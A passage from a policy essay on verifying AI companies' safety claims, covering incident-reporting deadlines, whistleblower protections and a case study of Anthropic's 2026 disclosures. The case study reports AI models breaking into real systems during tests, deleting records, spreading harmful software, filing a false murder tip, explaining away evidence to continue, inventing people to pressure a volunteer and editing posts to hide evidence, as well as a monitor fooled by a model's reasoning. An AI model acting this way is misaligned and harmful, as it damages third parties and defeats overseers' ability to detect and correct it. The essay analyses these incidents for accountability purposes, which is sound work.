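- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

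Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth could apply. Arnold and Llerena think the models may have deceived OpenAI, and that the test wasn't designed to provoke this particular behaviour. They think the hardest condition to show is that the break-in materially raised the risk of catastrophe. A company may not be able to judge that until it has investigated, and the law doesn't require a report until the company knows. New York's shorter deadline wouldn't have helped, because New York uses the same definition.

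The public learned of the break-in quickly, mainly because there was a victim. According to KQED, Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, so Hugging Face acted much like an outside finder. Another incident took longer to come out. AI agents hijacked a German website in May, and Reuters linked them to OpenAI in September. If OpenAI knew about this at the time, a 90-day deadline would have required it to tell the public by 29 August at the latest.

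OpenAI has since asked California for a tougher law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. On 18 November the state published recommendations to widen incident reporting and let officials order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). These are not law yet. A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (2026), also argues that California needs fuller information about serious incidents. (One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

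Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report unexpected behaviour and failures of safeguards before anyone is hurt. If a full report would interfere with handling the incident, the company could send a short notice first. Their proposal would also let governments warn the public and other companies at risk. But like current laws, it sets no deadline for telling the public.

### Where the comparison with software fails

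Programmers can often fix a software flaw by correcting a few lines of code. A fault in an AI model may come from the billions of numbers set during training, and retraining may make the fault rarer without removing it. Suppose a model helps with a forbidden request in 8% of attempts, and retraining cuts this to 0.5%. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 50 would still succeed. If people have downloaded the model, the company can't retrain their copies.

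A flaw may never be fixed, so by the deadline the company should have to say what it changed and how often the fault still occurs. It could leave out the wording that gets past its safeguards, since that wording might keep working for years. Project Zero's 2025 rule is a useful precedent because it separates announcing that a flaw exists from explaining how to exploit it. An AI company could likewise announce within a week which model was involved and what kind of harm was possible, and explain the rest later.

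AI faults can also be hard to reproduce, because a model may answer the same request differently each time. If a fault appears in 1% of runs, an outsider who tries 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it, and needs about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. A company could call such a fault theoretical more plausibly than software makers did in the 1990s, and an outsider could raise a false alarm after one strange answer. Both should publish the exact model version, the instructions they gave it and the number of runs, including those in which the fault did not appear.

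Deadlines are hardest to set when the flaw is in a model that the company has not released. Nobody outside the company can test the model, and the company can reasonably say that customers are in no danger because they don't have it. But an unreleased model can still endanger outsiders, as OpenAI's did Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena expect companies to use their own most capable models before anyone else does, so the most serious incidents may involve models that outsiders have never seen.

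For these models, someone else has to do the outside finder's job. An auditor with access to the company's incident log could record the date of each entry, set a deadline 90 days later and decide whether to extend it. The auditor would also need the right to publish once the deadline passed, because a company that can veto publication controls the deadline.

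## Protecting employees who disagree and penalising false statements

An auditor works mostly from a company's written records, but employees often know what is missing from them. If employees are free to contradict the company, its other scientists also become more believable.

Suppose a company says its product has passed every safety test, and an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that the claim is false. If it is false, 40 employees know. If each of them has a 5% chance of saying so publicly within a year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If nobody speaks in that year, the outsider can lower the estimate from 30% to about 5%. But if contracts and fear cut each employee's chance of speaking to 0.5%, the estimate falls only to 26% after a year of silence.

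An honest company that gags its staff therefore weakens its own credibility, because outsiders can no longer take the employees' silence as a good sign. The calculation assumes that employees decide independently whether to speak up and never raise a false alarm, but 40 people who fear the same manager may all keep quiet.

### Jeffrey Wigand

In 1989, Brown & Williamson, then the third-largest American cigarette maker, hired the biochemist Jeffrey Wigand to run its research. It fired him in March 1993 and later that year accused him of breaking a confidentiality agreement. He signed a stricter one to keep his severance pay and his family's health insurance.

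In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Wigand soon began helping the FDA in confidence. In November 1995 he testified in Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry that his former chief executive had lied to Congress and that company lawyers had edited scientists' records. He also said the company had kept using a flavouring in pipe tobacco after learning that it caused tumours in animals.

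Brown & Williamson denied Wigand's claims and sued him. CBS had already interviewed him but held the interview back because its lawyers feared a lawsuit for encouraging him to break his contract, even though CBS had never signed it. CBS aired the interview in February 1996, after *The Wall Street Journal* printed his testimony. Brown & Williamson also gave reporters a 500-page dossier on Wigand's character, and the *Journal* found that much of it rested on weak evidence.

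Wigand had a grievance against Brown & Williamson, so outsiders had some reason to doubt him. But a paralegal had separately leaked thousands of pages of the company's files, including a 1963 note in which its top lawyer called nicotine addictive. Wigand could explain what such papers meant, and because of the papers, outsiders did not have to rely on his word alone. The company dropped its lawsuit against him as part of the industry's 1997 settlement talks with the states.

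### Who exposes corporate fraud

Employees expose more corporate fraud than auditors or any single regulator. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how reported frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees revealed 19% of them, industry regulators 16%, auditors 14%, the media 14% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, 6%.

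Money seems to make people more likely to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of what it recovers, usually 15 to 30%. This matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. In the 2010 published version of their study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed a much larger share of frauds in health care than in other industries. In a 2009 draft, they concluded that access to information also makes people significantly more likely to come forward.

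Health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards. For example, false bills leave a paper trail, which may make fraud easier to prove. The 2007 version found no increase in frivolous suits, although rewards might be expected to attract baseless accusations. Rewards may also deter fraud that nobody would have caught. Leder-Luis estimates in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* that $1.9 billion in whistleblower settlements saved Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, nearly $19 billion by deterring fraud.

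Even whistleblowers who win their suits can suffer personally. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* reports that such suits recovered more than $9 billion from 1996 to 2005. *Importance of Whistleblowers to Reducing Fraud* (2012), from an advocacy group, cites a survey of 22 employees who won such cases, six of whom reported divorce or other serious trouble at home.

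Rewards would be harder to arrange for AI safety. A company that misleads people about a dangerous model may not have taken government money, so there may be nothing to recover and share. A share of a fine could work instead, but only if the fine is large.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

A non-disparagement agreement forbids a current or former employee to criticise the company. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed OpenAI's agreement for departing staff. According to her summary, quoted by Willison (2024), it banned them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

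Daniel Kokotajlo refused, though this put nearly $2 million at risk. He told Vox, in an interview excerpted in *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, that he had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle human-level AI responsibly.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the clause (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). He also said he was embarrassed and that the clause should never have been in any document (full statement in Pixel Envy, *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Vox then published company papers that contained similar terms and carried his signature, though he may not have read them closely.

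It matters little that OpenAI never enforced the clause. People who signed and stayed silent gave it no reason to.

Within a week OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity and said it was releasing former staff from the ban. *OpenAI Fallout* notes that nobody had confirmed whether every former employee received the message. This was hard for outsiders to check, because anyone still bound by the agreement could not have said so.

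### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. The company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding equity or other benefits that people have earned.
2. It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
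3. It will let current and former staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

All four of the signatories who still worked at OpenAI left out their names, which says something about how safe they felt.

The fourth demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because employees would decide for themselves when the other channels had failed. They might also reveal something that helps a competitor or a criminal. To narrow the problem, William Saunders, who signed the letter, separates trade secrets, which would help another company copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. An employee could then reveal that a model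 had escaped its test environment without revealing how the company trained it. But a description of a flaw can still help criminals even if it isn't a trade secret.

Staff at the leading labs now criticise their employers in public, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, but those who speak out may not be typical. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denies discriminating against him. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may decide not to risk objecting themselves.

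### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal conduct. This leaves a gap in AI, where a company can do something very dangerous without breaking a law. The table compares two sets of rules in force with the main US federal proposal.

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful but dangerous conduct | Only catastrophic risks, and only for some staff | Not as such | Yes, if the company fails to respond properly to a serious danger |
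| Former staff | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Contractors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Telling the public | No | In some cases | No |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives the most protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The largest companies must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting, send them monthly updates and pass their reports to the directors every quarter.

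SB 53 uses the same definition of catastrophic risk for whistleblower protections as for incident reports. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that an employee who expects 49 deaths, just under the threshold, may have no protection. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* warns that companies will go to court over the definition's wording to narrow the law.

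Other employees can still report breaches of the law, including SB 53 itself. SB 53 bans companies from misleading people about catastrophic risk, so any employee who reasonably believes their company has done so can tell the attorney general. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this is the first time staff have had such a right. An employee at an AI company could use it to contradict the chief executive, but SB 53 would not protect an employee who went to the press, as Wigand did when he spoke to CBS.

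Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for the law's protections. One amendment excluded contractors, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, even though AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue. Employees' right to sue matters more, because once they show that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. That burden of proof could decide a dispute like the one at OpenAI.

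In the EU, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, and since August 2026 it has applied to the AI Act. It covers former staff, contractors, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. It doesn't protect reports of lawful conduct, but the AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger may be a breach. It is less clear how much the directive would help a researcher based in San Francisco.

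### Bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the federal proposal in the table, would fill most of the gaps in SB 53. It would protect anyone who reports that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double their lost pay, and employees could not sign away these rights in a contract.

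Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was referred to a committee that month. More than a year later, Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed that referral as the latest action, although 22 groups had written in support (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

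The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, included whistleblower protections, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that this bill dropped the protections and would override SB 53. If so, it could leave employees with less protection than they have now.

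In October Trahan and two other members of Congress introduced a separate bill to protect people who expose wrongdoing at companies that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) regulates. It covers former workplaces as well as current ones, according to the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

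### Penalties for false statements

SB 53 forbids any frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The ban covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance. It exempts statements only if they were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Robert Kehoe may have sincerely believed that lead was a normal part of the human body, but under such a rule a court could still have asked whether this was reasonable when his comparison group worked in a contaminated plant.

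Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, and only the largest developers have to pay it. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation. If a false assurance earns a company $20 million and has a 10% chance of being proved false in court, the fine would have to exceed $200 million to make the lie unprofitable. If protected employees came forward and raised that chance to 50%, a fine of just over $40 million would be enough. A $1 million fine is far too small in either case. A whistleblower who received 30% of it would get $300,000, much less than Kokotajlo risked.

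The ban also covers only catastrophic risk. If a company misled people about its chatbot's effect on children, for instance, other laws would apply, chiefly consumer protection law. The FTC can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. But it usually can't fine a company for a first offence, and it may have no power over statements made only to officials or other scientists.

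In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC also wanted Anthropic's executives to testify (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The subpoenas are not evidence that either company lied, but they let officials compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. Outsiders could make the same comparison for Exxon only decades later.

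Anthropic has faced further rules since it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Investors can sue the company over a false statement that mattered to them in the document it used to sell the shares, without proving that it meant to mislead them. For later statements, they generally have to prove intent or recklessness. Staff of listed companies also have legal protection when they report securities fraud, and the SEC can pay them 10 to 30% of any penalties it collects in large cases. A researcher who reports Anthropic for misleading investors about a model's safety therefore has better protection, and more to gain, than one who reports it for misleading only the public.

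Securities law protects investors, though, and a false statement can endanger the public without affecting the share price. SB 53 prioritises public safety and doesn't count a fall in the value of shares as damage.

### New York against ExxonMobil

New York State's case against ExxonMobil shows how hard it can be to prove that a company misled people, even with access to its files. The state investigated for about three years before suing in October 2018. ExxonMobil had told investors that its planning included a "proxy cost" of carbon to allow for future climate rules, and the state said that the company had used lower figures internally. The state did not try to prove that ExxonMobil had lied about climate science.

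New York's securities law didn't require the state to prove intent. But ExxonMobil argued that its public figures estimated how climate rules would affect worldwide demand for oil and gas, while its internal figures estimated what a particular project would have to pay for its own emissions. After a trial, Justice Barry Ostrager ruled in December 2019 that the state had not shown that the company had misled any reasonable investor about something important. He added that his decision did not excuse ExxonMobil's contribution to climate change.

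The ruling therefore doesn't clear the company's advertisements, which were about whether people were warming the planet. It shows that finding two different numbers isn't enough if the company can plausibly say they measure different things. An AI company could make the same defence if its safety claim and its worrying test results concerned different versions of a model. This is another reason to make it name the version each time.

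### Does liability make scientists say less?

A company that can be sued for what its scientists say has a reason to limit what they say. Its lawyers may delete an honest estimate and leave a sentence too vague to be false. They may also discourage research that could produce awkward results, as four Meta employees say the company's lawyers did.

The best evidence comes from company profit forecasts, and it is mixed. A 1995 US law made it harder to sue listed companies over forecasts that turned out to be wrong. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) found that high-technology firms published more forecasts after the law changed. But *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2019) found that, after other legal changes, companies published fewer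 forecasts when the risk of a lawsuit fell. One possible reason is that companies sometimes publish bad news early to avoid being sued for hiding it. Nobody knows whether scientists' warnings about AI would follow either pattern.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements took effect in January 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed embarrassing incidents later that year. The ban didn't silence them, though they might have said more without it.

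A law is most likely to cause silence when it punishes false statements but lets companies say nothing. SB 53 partly avoids this by requiring the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new model. It also fines the company rather than the scientist, who could otherwise be ruined by a fine for one careless sentence. Legislators could reduce the fine for a company that corrects a false statement before anyone else exposes it, which would give its lawyers a reason to want its scientists to speak up.

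## Applying the checks to one AI company's report of its own failures

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. It published a longer analysis on 9 September and a report on milder cases on 9 October. Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from Anthropic itself, so they are a good case for testing the checks.

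### What Anthropic reported

The break-ins happened during exercises that measure how well a model can carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. But a mistake in a test environment run by Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left them connected, and they attacked real systems while looking for the exercise's answer. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), one model got into a company's database, and another published harmful software that ran on 15 outside computers. A third broke into one company's application and stopped when it identified the target as real.

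In the September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic added a fourth break-in that its first search had missed. It also disclosed that the model in the database had deleted records, which Anthropic had not mentioned in July. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less serious behaviour, such as bypassing a restriction to reach paid data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and did not name the organisations, partly because they asked it not to.

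In one case, Anthropic had asked a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a police website, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The Philadelphia police publicly called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable" and said that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families" (Associated Press, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

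| Incident | Happened | Anthropic found it | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three break-ins | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Fourth break-in | January | August | 9 September |
| False tip to police | 18 July | By 7 October | 9 October |

### The verdicts

| Check | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Could outsiders have found out without the company? | Failed | The two victims Anthropic reached first had noticed nothing |
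| Did the company speak against its own interest? | Cannot be told | It interrupted its own work, but may have gained a name for candour before selling shares |
| Do its statements match its internal records? | Cannot be told | It published the record of only one of the seven runs |
| Did it list its tests in advance? | Failed | It announced its follow-up tests together with their results |
| Did outsiders analyse the evidence? | Failed | Anthropic did the analysis in its reports, partly with its own models |
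| Did the writers declare their interests? | Failed | Everyone can see who employs them, but the July report doesn't mention what they own |
| Did outsiders get access to the evidence? | Passed | METR may read the transcripts and question staff |
| Did the company publish promptly? | Passed | It published within 90 days of finding each incident |
| Would a false statement have cost it much? | Failed | California's fine is at most $1 million and might not have applied |

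Some of these verdicts matter more than others. The missing declaration hardly matters, because nobody would mistake Anthropic's reports for independent work.

The report passes the check for prompt publication, but Anthropic was slower to tell some of the people affected. It told the victims of the first break-ins three days after discovering the break-ins, but it told the police about the false tip only on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent the tip. Ninety days may be reasonable for telling the public about a flaw, but it is far too long for telling detectives that a tip is false. A rule should therefore set a separate, much shorter deadline for telling the people affected.

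Anthropic also only partly passes the check on access. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may give it confidential information. But Anthropic's summary of the agreement doesn't mention who pays METR or whether METR can publish without permission. The investigation has already been useful, though, because Anthropic found the fourth break-in while collecting transcripts for METR.

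### An explanation that lasted six weeks

In July Anthropic called the break-ins closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the faulty set-up was more to blame than the models. It argued that the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the simulation. Its evidence was the reasoning the models wrote as they worked.

On 10 August, more than 20 members of Congress asked Anthropic why this was good enough, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). They pointed out that the company's own researchers had found that a model's written reasoning often leaves out what drives its behaviour. ExxonMobil's advertisements had likewise contradicted its own scientists.

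Anthropic withdrew the explanation in September. Its researchers had restarted the worst incident, the one with the harmful software, from various points and edited what the model saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. When shown the same evidence, copies of the model that had not been working on the task were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

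A more encouraging finding from July also looked weaker after the researchers reran the incident behind it. Anthropic had stressed that its newest model stopped by itself, though it warned against reading much into one case. In the reruns, the model usually carried on with the attack.

The July explanation suited Anthropic, because a faulty test environment is easier to fix than a faulty model, but it may have been an honest mistake. Anthropic said it had rushed to disclose the incidents and should not have made such strong claims. It could have published the facts just as quickly and waited to explain them until it had tested an explanation.

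The day after the September report, Anthropic corrected two details. The harmful software had been available for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the third model had got into one neighbouring system, not several. The operators of the website that hosted the software could have caught the first error, but only someone with Anthropic's records was likely to catch the second.

### What the search could have missed

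Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs. After finding the fourth break-in, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage screened them for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million, about 2%, to Claude for review. This second search found the four known break-ins again and nothing else as serious.

Finding all four incidents again is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search that misses a quarter of such incidents would still find all four about 32% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like before it started searching, which probably made them easier to find than an incident it didn't know about.

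Relying on a model to read another model's transcripts is also risky. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems, itself built on a Claude model, on the record of the worst incident. The system flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about half. The big search used a different method and caught this incident, but people should still read a random sample of the transcripts that Claude cleared.

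Anthropic's follow-up tests suggest that its newer models behave better. In a simulated version of the worst incident, the original model, Mythos 5, did something severely harmful roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. In 12 other test scenarios, the newer models were less likely to explain away inconvenient evidence. But Anthropic had built those scenarios to bring out the fault in Mythos 5 and other existing models, so the results could make a newer model look better than it is.

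Suppose two equally flawed models each fail in 20 of 100 scenarios, but only 8 scenarios trip both. A company that tests both models only on the 20 scenarios where the older one fails will report that failures fell from 20 to 8, a 60% drop. Nothing suggests that Anthropic set out to do this, but a list of scenarios published in advance would have ruled it out.

### Gains and losses before the share sale

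The incidents led Anthropic to pause outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests, along with some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The disclosures gave members of Congress grounds to call for a full investigation.

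Some observers saw advantages for the company in the report, as they had in its general warnings about AI. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta jokingly summed up its message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." Anthropic ended its July report with a list of differences from OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and most of them favoured Anthropic. But it also wrote that its models had used only basic techniques, which is an odd thing to volunteer if it wanted them to look powerful.

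Anthropic's first disclosure also came when the White House had only days left to draw up a voluntary framework for advanced models, according to SAN's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. A company in that position might disclose its failures to support regulation, or to show that it can manage without regulation.

The coming share sale made hiding the break-ins riskier, because investors could have sued. Even a dishonest company with good legal advice would have disclosed the incidents before November, so the timing is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives.

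Anthropic's admission about how it trained Mythos 5 is more revealing. The company made two versions of the model, one of them trained partly on exercises that teach a model to accept failure when it can't finish a task legitimately. Staff found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it even though it had scored slightly worse on alignment tests. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's bad behaviour. No victim or outside tester could have discovered this, and Anthropic disclosed it to future customers and shareholders ten weeks before the sale.

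### How other developers' incidents came out

Anthropic began looking for incidents of its own two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had less choice about going public, because Hugging Face had already spoken publicly about the break-in.

Meta and Google later confirmed similar incidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported Meta's in August 2026, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* reported Google's in September. Two competitors had already admitted incidents by then, so admitting one probably did less harm to Meta and Google than going first would have. To judge how open each company was, a reader would need to know whether it came forward or was answering a reporter who already had the story.

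Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a further case in its own tests. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and the institute told the public a week later in its *Incident Report* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the models internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, they took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, a model invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

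In September Anthropic wrote that Claude had never tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents in the four break-ins. But in the institute's British tests, the model that invented people also edited its earlier posts to look harmless when someone challenged it. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind. Anthropic disclosed that its report left out the British incident and said it planned to analyse it too. Its reassurance was accurate for the incidents it covered, but a reader who took it as a description of how Mythos 5 behaves would have been wrong.

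### Does admitting failures prove honesty?

Anthropic's defenders can point out that it searched for break-ins the victims had not noticed, and then told the victims. The British discovery can't have forced Anthropic to tell them, because it had begun doing so the day before. Critics can answer that, after OpenAI's announcement, every AI company was going to face questions about its own tests, and that a company that admits some failures may be hiding worse ones.

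An admission is better evidence of honesty when outsiders were unlikely to discover the failure. Suppose 50 of 100 companies publish every failure they find. The other 50 publish every failure that outsiders would discover anyway, plus one in five of the rest to look open. If a company admits a failure that outsiders would have discovered, the chance that it is one of the fully open companies stays at 50%. If it admits one that they would not have discovered, the chance rises to 83%, because all 50 open companies would have published it but only 10 of the others would have.

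Anthropic's admission about training Mythos 5 belongs in the second group, and the first three break-ins mostly do too. The false tip is harder to place. It is poor advertising because it does nothing to make Claude look powerful, but Anthropic could not count on the police to stay quiet once it had told them.

Even a company that is probably open may have missed incidents or described them too mildly. The false tip seems to fall under what Anthropic called "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". Few readers would have guessed that this could mean a tip about a murder. Anthropic may have had good reasons to be vague, but affected organisations should be free to describe what happened in their own words.

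In their August letter, the members of Congress asked how many times in the past year a model used inside Anthropic had gone beyond its authorised limits, and how many of those cases the company had disclosed to anyone. These figures would best show whether Anthropic was being selective. Readers could be fairly confident that they had seen most of the problem if the company had disclosed 8 of 10 cases, but not if it had disclosed 8 of 400.

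Anthropic has promised to set clear criteria for which incidents it will report and when. If it publishes the criteria before the next incident, an auditor could randomly sample the company's incident log and count the incidents that met them but went unreported.
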